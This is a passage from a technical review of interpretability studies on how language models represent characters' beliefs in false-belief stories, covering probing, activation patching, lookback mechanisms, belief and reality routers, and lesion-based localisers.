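| DeepSeek-7B | belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering made Mistral more accurate on false beliefs and moderately less accurate on true ones, but it got both versions right much more often. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points, but it hardly improved at getting both versions right. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that characters are mistaken, without making it much better at telling when they are.

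### Twelve models and the residual stream

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of stories with 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, all released in 2023. It probed the residual stream instead of single heads. The oracle label was readable in the first layers, and accuracy quickly approached 100%. Even Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, reached 95%. The protagonist label became readable only at intermediate depth, and with lower accuracy.

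Larger models did better on the protagonist label. In Llama-2, accuracy at the best layer rose from roughly 65% with 7 billion parameters to roughly 85% with 70 billion. Training the models as chatbots added 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that larger OLMo 2 models also answer more false-belief questions correctly.

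The results for Pythia are much less convincing. Its best-layer accuracy rose from roughly 20% in the smallest model to about 60% in the largest, but much of that improvement was below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in the early layers was also below chance in both families. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem but had raised every score below 50% to 50%. The Mistral results therefore make accuracy in the early layers look closer to chance than it was.

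Overfitting alone should give scores near 50%, however. The scores may have been lower because some versions of a story were in the training set and others in the test set. In an early layer, the four versions of the Noor story might still form the square described earlier, with the two "true" versions diagonally opposite. Any linear probe would then give both diagonal pairs the same total score. Suppose the probe has learned to give one "true" version +2 and both "false" versions −2. The remaining "true" version must then get −6, so the probe classifies it as false with high confidence. This would also explain why the early-layer scores returned to chance when the researchers stopped training after fewer than ten steps, before the probe could fit individual stories. If this is what happened, the steep rise in scores from the early layers to the middle ones exaggerates how much the representation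 changes.

The researchers ran two controls. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, although that is a weak test for the reasons given earlier. In the more useful control, the researchers reduced each activation vector to a much smaller number of main directions, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. This makes it less likely that the Llama-2 results come from the size of the probes.

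Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts. Accuracy on the protagonist label generally fell when they added ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. It also fell when they specified that the statement was about the end of the story, which they had expected to help. Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high, at around 95% even with the irrelevant statement. They conclude that models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. Stating what the character believed at the start did raise accuracy on the protagonist label, but in a false-belief story the character still believes this at the end, so the extra sentence reveals the answer.

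In a final experiment, the researchers steered the models with a vector, the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. The researchers interpret the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. However, steering also improved answers about stories in which nothing relevant to the character's belief changed, so the vector may partly push the model toward correct answers in general.

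### Why might the oracle label appear first?

Bortoletto and colleagues could read the oracle label from the first layers, where Zhu and colleagues found few informative attention heads. The results probably differ partly because Bortoletto and colleagues probed the residual stream instead of single heads. If thirty early heads each carried a weak signal about the label, a probe on any one of them might fail, but a probe on the residual stream could combine the signals.

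A probe could also do well on the oracle label by recognizing statements about mishaps, without using the story. Many of the stories involve a mishap, such as a monkey eating Ravi's ripe mangoes, a cat crushing Juan's tomatoes, or Aiko's flowers wilting in the cold. The change always happens, so the statement describing the new situation is always true. This shortcut would explain how a six-layer model reached 95% and why changing the prompt made so little difference. It doesn't work for every story, since some changes, such as between oat milk and almond milk, aren't mishaps. Training a probe on the statements without their stories would show how much the shortcut matters.

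The protagonist label has no such shortcut, because it also depends on whether Juan noticed. The oracle label may therefore appear in earlier layers because it is easier to predict, not because models work out the facts first and the character's belief afterwards. In Mistral-7B, the best heads for the protagonist label came slightly before those for the oracle label, which is also evidence against that sequence.

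*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes the Mistral results to mean that models can recognize that someone else's belief differs from their own. This goes further than the evidence, because the oracle probes may have mostly detected mishaps rather than the model's own view of the story. As noted earlier, a protagonist probe can also succeed even if the model has no representation of minds.

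Both teams measured at the last token of the statement, so their depth profiles show at which layer the belief becomes readable there. Causal experiments by Prakash et al. (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, and by Steele and colleagues suggest that the model may hold the parts of the belief at earlier tokens and combine them only when needed to answer a question.

### Does the belief stay readable in late layers?

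*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned the false-belief task into short videos with written descriptions. Two colored triangles move around a simple map with three rooms. The yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to the purple room, and the yellow one can see this only if it left the door open. The researchers probed every attention head of two models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL.

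In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle to the final layers predicted the yellow triangle's belief, but those in the initial layers did not. One of the predictive heads was in layer 28 of 32, far later than the best heads in Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that beliefs about such a simple world pass easily to the final layers.

The videos may offer a simpler explanation. When the door was closed, the examples labeled correct used a video restricted to what the yellow triangle could see, and those labeled incorrect used a video that showed everything. A probe could score well by detecting which video the model received. The late layers might then contain information about the input rather than about anyone's belief.

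The steering results only weakly support their interpretation. Steering raised the share of cases in which LLaVA-Next-Video got both the open-door and closed-door versions right from 0.8% to 22.0%, but random guessing between two options would give 25%. Qwen2-VL started with 97.0% on false beliefs and 26.6% on true ones, so it usually answered that the yellow triangle was mistaken even when the door was open. After steering, it reportedly scored 97.4% and 60.4%, and got both versions right in 31.2% of cases. These figures can't all come from the same run on the same stories, because a model with those two separate scores would get both versions right at least 57.8% of the time. The researchers may have picked different steering settings for each score, in which case the separate gains overstate what a single setting achieves.

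*From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that belief is strongest in the middle layers and weaker in later ones. This seems to conflict with the video results, but the paper studies the model's own beliefs rather than a character's. It defines a model as believing a statement if the model acts as it would after observing that the statement was true. A model's own acceptance of a statement could fade in the late layers while its representation of a character's belief remained, so the finding doesn't show whether Noor's belief stays readable up to the last layer.

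## Which layers does a model use to answer what a character believes?

Researchers patch activations to find which layers a model uses when it answers a question about Noor's belief, since a probe can't show this. The results depend on the token they patch as well as the layer. In one 80-layer model, patching the story's words can redirect the answer up to about layer 38, and patching the end of the question can do so from layer 34 onward. The answer appears only after layer 56.

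### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash et al. wrote CausalToM, a set of short stories in which they could change one detail without changing the rest. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character has no way to tell. For example, Bob believes that the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup.

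Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 pairs of stories that it answered correctly. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The question comes after the story, so the model has to process the word "coffee" without any information about what the question will be. According to Prakash et al., it solves this by labelling things in order and looking them up later, in three steps:

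1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in a small subspace of the token's vector that encodes whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. Attention heads copy the IDs of the character and the container to the drink's token. The token "coffee" then carries "second character, second container" as well as its own ID, "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Heads at the colon find the drink whose stored IDs match and bring back its ID, "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
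3. The colon now holds "second drink" but not the word "coffee". Other heads find the drink with that ID and copy the word to the colon. This is the answer lookback.

Both lookbacks work in the same way. The model puts one copy of some information, the address, next to content that it may need later. It puts another copy, the pointer, at the token where it needs that content. An attention head then matches the two. It computes a query vector q from the later token and a key vector k from each earlier one, and attends to each earlier token in proportion to

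exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the two vectors. The pointer determines q and the address determines k, so most of the attention goes to the token where they match.

### An answer that neither run would give

The best evidence for this account is an experiment on the answer lookback. The original story is the one above, and the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with, say, water. The question is the same, and the answer is "tea". The researchers patch the colon's vector from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. There are three likely results:

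- "Coffee" would mean that the vector at that layer doesn't affect the answer.
- "Tea" would mean that the vector already contains the answer word.
- "Beer" would mean that the vector contains the label "first drink", which later layers look up in the original story.

Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

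In most patching experiments, the answer changes to the one from the other run, so the patch may have carried the answer itself or something correlated with it. Here the patch can't have carried the word "beer", because the story it came from doesn't mention beer. Random damage might sometimes turn "coffee" into "beer", the only other drink in the story, but it wouldn't do so reliably across 19 layers and then switch to "tea". The results were the same when the researchers patched only a small subspace of the vector.

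The experiment does not establish what the label refers to. The first drink always belongs to the first character and the first container, so the label at the colon could mean "first sentence" rather than "first drink".

Similar experiments located the earlier steps:

| Tokens patched | Layers | Relative depth | What the patch changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | 0.25–0.43 | their ordering IDs |
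| Drinks in the story | 33–38 | 0.41–0.48 | the IDs stored with each drink |
| Colon at the end | 34–52 | 0.43–0.65 | which drink the model looks up |
| Colon at the end | after 56 | above 0.70 | the answer word |

For the drinks, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors for the same words from the reversed story. The text stayed the same, but the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The patches had swapped the drinks' IDs, so "beer" now carried "second character, second container", which the model looks for when asked about Carla's cup.

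In the experiment on characters and containers, swapping their IDs changed both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer should have stayed the same, which it mostly did. When the researchers also froze the vectors of the drinks, only the pointer could change, and the answer switched to the other drink.

### When one character can see the other

Some CausalToM stories add a sentence about who can see whom. For example, if a story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob believes that the cup contains coffee. Prakash et al. took stories in which the right answer was "unknown" and patched in activations from versions in which the character could see. Patching the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and everything after it in layers after 31. In layers 24 to 31, only patching both sets of tokens together changed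 the answer.

They explain the gap with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. On this view, the visibility sentence contains an address and the question contains a pointer, so patching only one of them leaves the two mismatched. A simpler process could also produce the gap. If the model gradually copied the information from the visibility sentence to the question over layers 24 to 31, patching either place partway through would replace only part of the information. Patching both would work under either explanation.

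It is also unclear what the visibility lookback would retrieve. The researchers speculate that it retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, based on the results of blocking attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences. The layers for visibility are therefore fairly well established, but the mechanism is less certain than that of the answer lookback.

### Other models, Noor's milk and longer lists

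Prakash et al. repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same sequence of steps. To save computing time, they patched only whole vectors in these models, not subspaces.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, a benchmark that includes the story about oat milk and almond milk. In one example, the model answers "almond milk", the second of the two states in the story. The researchers then paste in a vector from an unrelated story whose answer is "thrilling plot", the first state in that story. The model should now answer "oat milk", the first state in its own story. Such patches worked in layers 33 to 51, nearly the same range as for CausalToM, and the answer word itself appeared after layer 59. Patching the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26.

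The researchers call the BigToM results preliminary, because they couldn't run all the same experiments on those stories. The subspaces that carried the information also differed considerably between the two sets of stories. The layers and steps seem to carry over, but a direction found using the stories about Bob and Carla probably wouldn't control answers about Noor.

Stories with more characters are harder for the models. With three characters, containers and drinks, all three models answered correctly when no one could see anyone else, but none did so consistently when the story specified who could see whom. The researchers tested the mechanism only on the easier version, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found that it worked there too.

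Ordering IDs probably don't fully explain how models handle long stories. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied simple pairings without beliefs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", in nine models. Looking up the answer by position worked well for two or three pairs. With 20 pairs, it still worked at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's behavior. The models also found the answer through the word it was paired with, and by following a pointer to the answer word itself. A model that combined all three methods matched the language models' predictions with 95% agreement.

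### The blue cup and the red cup

No character in the CausalToM stories is ever mistaken. Each container gets one drink, so a character either has a true belief about it or has none. When the model answers that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, it could just be tracking what is in the cup. The BigToM stories include mistaken characters, but they provide weaker evidence about the mechanism.

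Steele and colleagues studied a case in which the two must come apart. The model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then completes one of three sentences:

- "Anna thinks the cup is" should end in "blue".
- "In fact the cup is" should end in "red".
- "The cup is" has no marked perspective, and the models usually completed it with "red".

They found two parts to the mechanism, at different tokens. The value slot, a subspace at the color word, holds the color. The router, a subspace at the last token of the question, determines whether the model answers with the color Anna believes is right or the real one.

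Changing the slot affects answers about belief and reality almost equally. To measure this, the researchers fitted a subspace to one kind of question and tested it on the other. A score of 100% would mean that the subspace controlled both kinds of answer equally well. A random subspace scored about 3%. The scores barely changed when the stories used materials instead of colors.

This result is not very surprising. The token is a color word, so changing any subspace that encodes which color word it is would probably change both kinds of answer.

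The router test is more revealing and follows the same logic as the beer experiment. The model would normally complete "The cup is" with "red". The researchers copy a small subspace into the last token from a separate text in which someone believes, for example, that a bowl is green. If the subspace carried a color, the model would answer "green". If it only selected the believed color, the model would answer "blue", the color the cup is believed to be.

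The answer was the believed color in 100% of cases and never the color from the other text. Copying in the reverse direction, from a text about reality, changed the completion of "Anna thinks the cup is" from "blue" to "red" every time.

The belief router and the reality router are different subspaces, at nearly right angles to each other. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 16% of the effect in the three main models:

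| Model | Slot: transfer between belief and reality | Router: largest effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |

Applying the deletion test described earlier to the reality router in OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the matching router cut correct answers about belief from 60% to 0% and about reality from 77% to 2%.

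In one control, copying the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers in Qwen models. The researchers think this happened because the copied activations differed slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. This problem doesn't affect the deletion test.

Steele and colleagues locate the layers much less precisely than the work on lookbacks does. They tested the slot at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, at relative depths from 0.25 to 0.75, or roughly layers 7 to 21 of 28. Transfer between belief and reality was 80% to 97% at all five. They say they have located the two parts only to this band, not to particular layers or attention heads.

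*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a follow-up on models of about 3 billion parameters, controlled the models' choice between reality and alternatives such as a painting or the past. It did so at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, layer 19 of 32 in Pythia-2.8b and layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3-3B. Only the Qwen layer came from a search. The other two came from a rule of thumb, so they don't show where the effect is strongest.

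### Why a probe at the color word would miss the router

The color word comes before the question, and attention heads draw only on earlier tokens, so the word's vector at each layer is the same whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality. A probe at that word therefore can't be used to determine which of the two the model will output.

The perfect probe score at the color word could therefore mislead a researcher. The model presumably needs a record of which sentence each color came from to find the right one later, but the router determines which color the model reports.

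The probe might be detecting what Prakash et al. call the address, which the router looks for. A researcher could test this by swapping only the information the probe detects between "blue" and "red" and checking whether the answers swap too. The slot experiments don't answer this question, because they changed the color but not the information about its source.

### Beliefs that the text states and beliefs that the model must infer

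Steele and colleagues compared asserted beliefs, which the text states ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), with derived beliefs, which the model has to infer from what a character saw. In one story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model should complete "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue".

Changing the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna switched the answer to Ben's color in about 99% of cases. Adding a similar sentence to a story with an asserted belief left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases in the Qwen models and 95% in Mistral-7B. So the models use what Carol saw to work out a derived belief, but rely on it little when the text states the belief.

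Asserted and derived beliefs seem to end up in much the same place. In the base models, which have no chatbot training, a subspace fitted to one kind controlled the other 74% to 97% as well as its own. The two eight-dimensional subspaces shared about three dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot version, the subspace for asserted beliefs controlled derived ones only 47% as well, while the subspace for derived beliefs controlled asserted ones 89% as well. One explanation is that chatbot training adds to the representation of derived beliefs, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct didn't show this imbalance.

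The researchers suggest that the model uses the visibility lookback to fill the slot for derived beliefs. However, their visibility test changed the text rather than the activations, so it shows that the answer depends on what Carol saw but not which layers compute this. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the patches to the visibility sentence place this computation roughly between layers 10 and 31. The same range may not hold for Qwen or Mistral.

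There is some early evidence on nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but each result comes from a single model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace fitted to simple beliefs controlled nested beliefs 90% as well. In Qwen2.5-14B, nested beliefs had a separate router.

### Is the router the lookback's pointer?

In both accounts, information about the color or drink stays at its own word in the story, and the last token initially holds information about which one to use. Both also rely on an experiment in which a patch produces an answer that neither run would have given. Because of these similarities, the router and the pointer could appear to be the same thing.

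The pointer in CausalToM may still be different from the router. The pointer identifies a particular character, such as "second character", whereas the router seems to select belief or reality. The stories about the cup had only one believer, so "use Anna's color" and "use the believed color" gave the same answer. A story in which Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is actually red would help distinguish the two.

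The model might instead bring both colors to the last token, where the router would select one without directing attention at all. Steele and colleagues provide a little support for this. Using the logit lens, they found that both colors scored well above unmentioned colors in the late layers of their smaller models, with different heads writing each one. But those prompts ended with "Consider the cup", which doesn't ask for either color, so it isn't surprising that both were available.

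Researchers could test whether the router is a pointer by changing it while holding the attention patterns of later layers fixed. If the router works by directing attention, the answer should stay the same. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports a related result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Changing a signal about whether a belief is outdated redirected the attention of later heads, and undoing part of that redirection moved the answer back toward the original.

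Steele and colleagues say that such a test is needed before anyone equates the router with the pointer, which seems right. Their follow-up goes further, describing the lookback and the router as two stages of one mechanism. All three teams used a version of Qwen2.5-14B, so it would be an obvious model for running both sets of experiments on the same stories.

Both accounts also rest on very few kinds of story. CausalToM has four templates, filled with 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. The work on the router used three main templates and a few colors. Tests on new combinations show that the results don't depend on particular words, but they don't show that the results would hold for a novel in which characters learn things gradually, lie to each other and change their minds.

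### Location means a layer and a token

Llama-3-70B-Instruct could reasonably be said to represent Carla's belief about the cup at several layers. At layer 35, the word "coffee" carries the IDs that connect it to Carla and the cup. At layer 45, the colon carries the label "second drink", but the word "coffee" reaches the colon only after layer 52. A study that measured at only one token would miss some of these representations.

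The choice of label matters for the same reason. A probe trained at the colon to name the drink would probably do badly at layer 45, because only the drink's position is encoded there, while a probe trained to predict "first" or "second" could do well. The drink probe would suggest that the belief appears about two-thirds of the way up the model, and the position probe would suggest that it appears before the halfway point.

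This makes results from different studies hard to compare. The best heads that Zhu et al. found in Mistral-7B were at a relative depth of 0.31, while the answer pointer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct starts at 0.43. Zhu et al. measured at the end of a statement and Prakash et al. at the end of a question, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Mistral computes beliefs earlier. A fair comparison would need the same stories and labels, with results for every layer at every important token.

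## Do these layers and units respond to beliefs in particular?

Much of what a model uses to answer false-belief questions doesn't seem specific to beliefs. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the attention heads that signal that a character's belief is out of date send much the same signal about an old photograph or a copied list in Python. Searches for units that respond to beliefs but not to matched material have given weak and inconsistent results. But some of those searches were too small to find much, and nobody has ruled such units out.

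### The false-photograph control

The outdated sticker on Noor's pitcher is a version of the false-photograph story, which psychologists use as a control. In a typical story, someone photographs a food truck, the owner drives the truck to another street, and the reader has to say where the truck is in the photograph. Answering correctly doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind.

In people, the right temporoparietal junction, an area toward the back of the right side of the brain, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same content in photographs, maps or signs. Sahin and colleagues summarize this research and also cite work that disputes what it means. For example, Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta questioned in 2011 whether the comparison tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states, or working memory. The region's activity patterns also reflect what someone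 believes but not whether the belief is true, which matters for the comparison with models.

Neuroscientists find this region with a functional localiser. Each volunteer reads false-belief and false-photograph stories in a scanner, and the researchers identify the brain areas that respond more to the belief stories. In a language model, researchers compute the t-statistic described earlier for every unit and select the top 1%. They then lesion those units, usually by setting them to zero. If the units matter for beliefs in particular, the lesion should reduce accuracy on belief questions more than lesioning other units does, and do less harm to performance on other tasks.

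### Clear language units, unclear belief units

The method works well for language. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, using 240 examples of each. When they lesioned the top 1% of units in five models, all five continued "The quick brown fox" with nonsense. When they lesioned as many random units instead, four of the models still completed the saying correctly, and the fifth replaced "dog" with "lamb". Across ten models, lesioning the top 0.125% of units clearly reduced scores on language benchmarks, while lesioning as many random units had little effect.

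The results for beliefs were much weaker. The researchers used the same stories as a brain-imaging localiser, ten about false beliefs and ten about false photographs, and then tested the lesioned models on ToMi. The lesion reduced accuracy on false-belief questions more than a random lesion did in only four of ten models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct. The effect in those four is highly significant, but AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped those models because they showed the effect. If the units had no special role, about half of the models would still show a larger drop than with a random lesion by chance, although the difference would usually be small.

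Ten stories of each kind may be too few to identify the units in a model that respond to beliefs. Roughly 1% of units would reach a t of 2.55 by chance, so the top 1% would score at least about that high even if no unit responded to beliefs. Ten stories are enough in brain studies, probably in part because neighboring points in the brain, unlike units in a model, tend to respond alike, so researchers can look for clusters.

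### When arithmetic units matter more

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters. They tested eleven language models on three sets of false-belief questions. They tested the other five, which also process images, only on problems with pictures.

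Lesioning the 1% of units that responded most to belief stories did not reduce accuracy on the belief questions significantly more than lesioning random units. The researchers also selected units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones. Lesioning these arithmetic units reduced accuracy on all three sets of belief questions more than lesioning the belief units did.

The comparison was uneven, so it doesn't establish that the localiser fails to find belief units. The arithmetic localiser used 100 problems of each kind, but the belief localiser used only the same ten stories of each kind as before. Many of the belief units probably scored highly by luck, so lesioning them may have been close to lesioning units at random. The models also had to answer with the letter of an option. A lesion that made a model worse at following this format would have lowered its score even if the model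 still tracked the character's belief.

Jamaa and colleagues were surprised that lesioning the lowest-ranked units also reduced accuracy, sometimes by more than lesioning the top ones. They describe these units as the least active, but they ranked units by t-values that could be negative. The lowest-ranked units for the belief localiser would then be those that respond most strongly to false photographs. Since photograph stories also involve outdated information, those units could plausibly help with false-belief questions.

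### A localiser with 1,400 stories

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems. They had GPT-5 write 100 stories for each of 14 conditions, based on stories from brain-imaging studies. For their control lesions, they chose units whose t-values were close to zero. They tested 20 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks about beliefs, intentions and emotions.

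Their main belief localiser compares stories about false beliefs and desires with four kinds of control story: false photographs and other outdated records, descriptions of people, descriptions of objects and animals, and physical cause and effect, such as a bottle bursting in a freezer. In the Qwen2.5 chat models, the units it selected are in the middle to late layers. Units selected with stories about irony and deceit are mostly in the last layers.

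The table shows how much the lesions reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The effects come from a type of regression whose estimates are normally in log-odds.

| Stories used to select the units | Drop after lesion | Drop beyond control lesion |
|---|---|---|
| All localisers combined in the analysis | 0.25 [0.14, 0.35] | 0.06 [0.02, 0.11] |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 [0.20, 0.47] | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] |
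| False beliefs and desires, strict version | 0.26 [0.13, 0.40] | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] |
| Beliefs in economic games | 0.59 [0.46, 0.73] | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] |
| Irony and deceit | 0.14 [0.01, 0.28] | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] |
| Moral intentions | 0.19 [0.05, 0.32] | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] |

For a model that would otherwise get 70% of questions right, the overall effect beyond the control lesion is only about one percentage point. The effect is about six points for the main belief localiser and eleven for the economic games. This is causal evidence that some of these units matter, but the evidence depends heavily on the stories used to select them.

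However, the main belief localiser doesn't separate beliefs from outdated information. It pools the target stories and pools the control stories, and half of the target stories involve outdated information, compared with a quarter of the control stories. It could therefore select a unit that responds equally to false beliefs and false photographs. The strict version prevents this by requiring a unit to respond more to each kind of target story than to each kind of control story. Lesioning the units it selects had an effect about three points larger than the control lesion, only half the difference found with the main version, and the interval reaches zero.

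The lesions also harmed other abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, where the model reads which object is in which box and then says what a given box contains, a task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. For most of the localisers, including the two with the largest effects, accuracy fell more on entity tracking than on any other kind of task. The lesion based on economic games also reduced scores on general language benchmarks. The researchers suggest that theory-of-mind tasks partly rely on the same mechanisms as entity tracking, which seems right. Their results show that the units contribute to answering belief questions, but not that they are specialized for them.

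### Alice's food truck and a copied list

Sahin and colleagues measured which heads matter when a belief goes out of date and which matter when a photograph does, then checked whether these were the same heads.

In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either leaves before the move or watches it. In the matching photograph story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move. They also wrote a version in Python, which in simplified form looks like this:

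```
a = ['D', 'R', '8']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'
```

Python counts from zero, so a[1] is the second item. Because b is a separate copy, b[1] is still 'R' after the last line, much as Alice's belief stays the same when she misses the move. If the middle line were b = a, both names would refer to the same list, and b[1] would be 'S'.

The researchers patched each of the model's 1,920 heads separately, at the last token of the prompt. In their most informative comparison, both prompts have the same right answer. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm to Juniper in one story and watch it move from Juniper to Elm in the other. In both, she believes the truck is on Elm. Copying a head's output from the first story into the second should change nothing if the head carries only the answer. If the head carries a signal to use the old location, the copied output should push the model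 toward "Juniper", which is wrong in both stories.

Most of the heads with this effect are in layers 29 to 35 of 48 (relative depths of about 0.60 to 0.73). In other pairs, the two stories had different answers, but Alice's belief was either outdated in both or up to date in both. The heads that mattered for those pairs are mostly in layers 36 to 46 (0.75 to 0.96). The order is similar in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which first selects which drink to look up and then retrieves the word.

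The two sets of heads overlap little. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects in the two comparisons had a correlation of 0.21. When a pair of stories differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98. The model seems to select the old or the new location and then retrieve it, using mostly different heads for each step.

### How similar are the three tasks?

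The table shows how closely the heads' effects matched between tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that every head had proportionally the same effect in both tasks.

| Tasks compared | Heads that signal outdated information | Heads that retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Most heads have almost no effect in any task, so these correlations mainly reflect the few dozen heads that do. They are still high for tasks with such different content. The retrieval heads aren't specific to outdated information either. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.91 with their effects in a plain story about where something is now.

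The correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and Python. Heads that respond only to beliefs should have lowered both correlations, so much of the difference between beliefs and photographs probably comes from something particular to the photograph stories.

The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it tests whether the signal from one task works in another. The researchers took 22 heads chosen using the belief stories and, for each head and task, found the direction separating outdated cases from up-to-date ones. They then added the direction from one task while the model worked on a second, scaling it to the usual size of the difference between outdated and up-to-date cases in the second task. The table gives the shift in the model's answer as a percentage of the shift from the second task's own direction.

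| Task being steered | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph direction changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the belief direction did, even though the researchers fitted and tested the belief direction on the same prompts, which should have given it an advantage. The effect almost disappeared when they gave each head a direction that belonged to another head, so arbitrary disturbance of these heads doesn't explain the result.

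Transfer to the Python task was much weaker. The heads may carry a somewhat different signal there, or transfer may be weaker because the researchers picked the heads for their effect on beliefs. The signal therefore seems largely shared between beliefs and photographs, and only partly shared with code.

### What does the shared signal represent?

In all the stories, an outdated belief or photograph matches the first location mentioned, so the heads might be causing the model to use the first location rather than the outdated one. Sahin and colleagues tested this with Python prompts in which the right answer appeared at the same position whether or not the list was a copy. Patching the heads still changed the answer, and the effects were about 89% to 99% as large as when the position varied.

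Another test suggests that the heads respond to whether a list is a copy, and hardly at all to whether the item in question is outdated. The test used cases where only the first item of the original list changed, so the copy was out of date as a whole but its second item still matched the original. The heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.28 with whether the list was a copy and 0.02 with whether the item had changed, each after accounting for the other factor. The outputs were also related to the item's position in the prompt, so this result is tentative. If it holds for stories, the heads would respond to the fact that Alice missed something, even if the question were about something that had stayed the same.

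The signal would then mean something like "use the separate version". This resembles what the router does in Steele and colleagues' work, and their follow-up also went beyond beliefs. Sahin and colleagues propose that their signal determines whether the model looks up the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then finds the right word.

How the signal leads to the answer is less clear. Changing it redirects the retrieval heads' attention but often leaves the answer the same. When the researchers added the direction for false beliefs to the residual stream after layer 41, the model gave the old location in only 31% of stories in which the character's belief was true. When they subtracted it from false-belief stories, the model gave the current location only 5% of the time. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries reversed 58% of the shift in the model's preference after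 the addition and 21% after the subtraction, so the signal must also affect the answer by other routes.

The experiments used only three story templates and one Python template. In a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, the heads that signal outdated information also came before those that retrieve the answer, and the heads for beliefs and photographs overlapped. The researchers did not repeat the steering experiments on Gemma, so the evidence that the signal transfers between tasks comes from one model.

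### The case for specialized social neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They compared 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, tasks from the same domain relied on many of the same neurons, while tasks from different domains shared far fewer.

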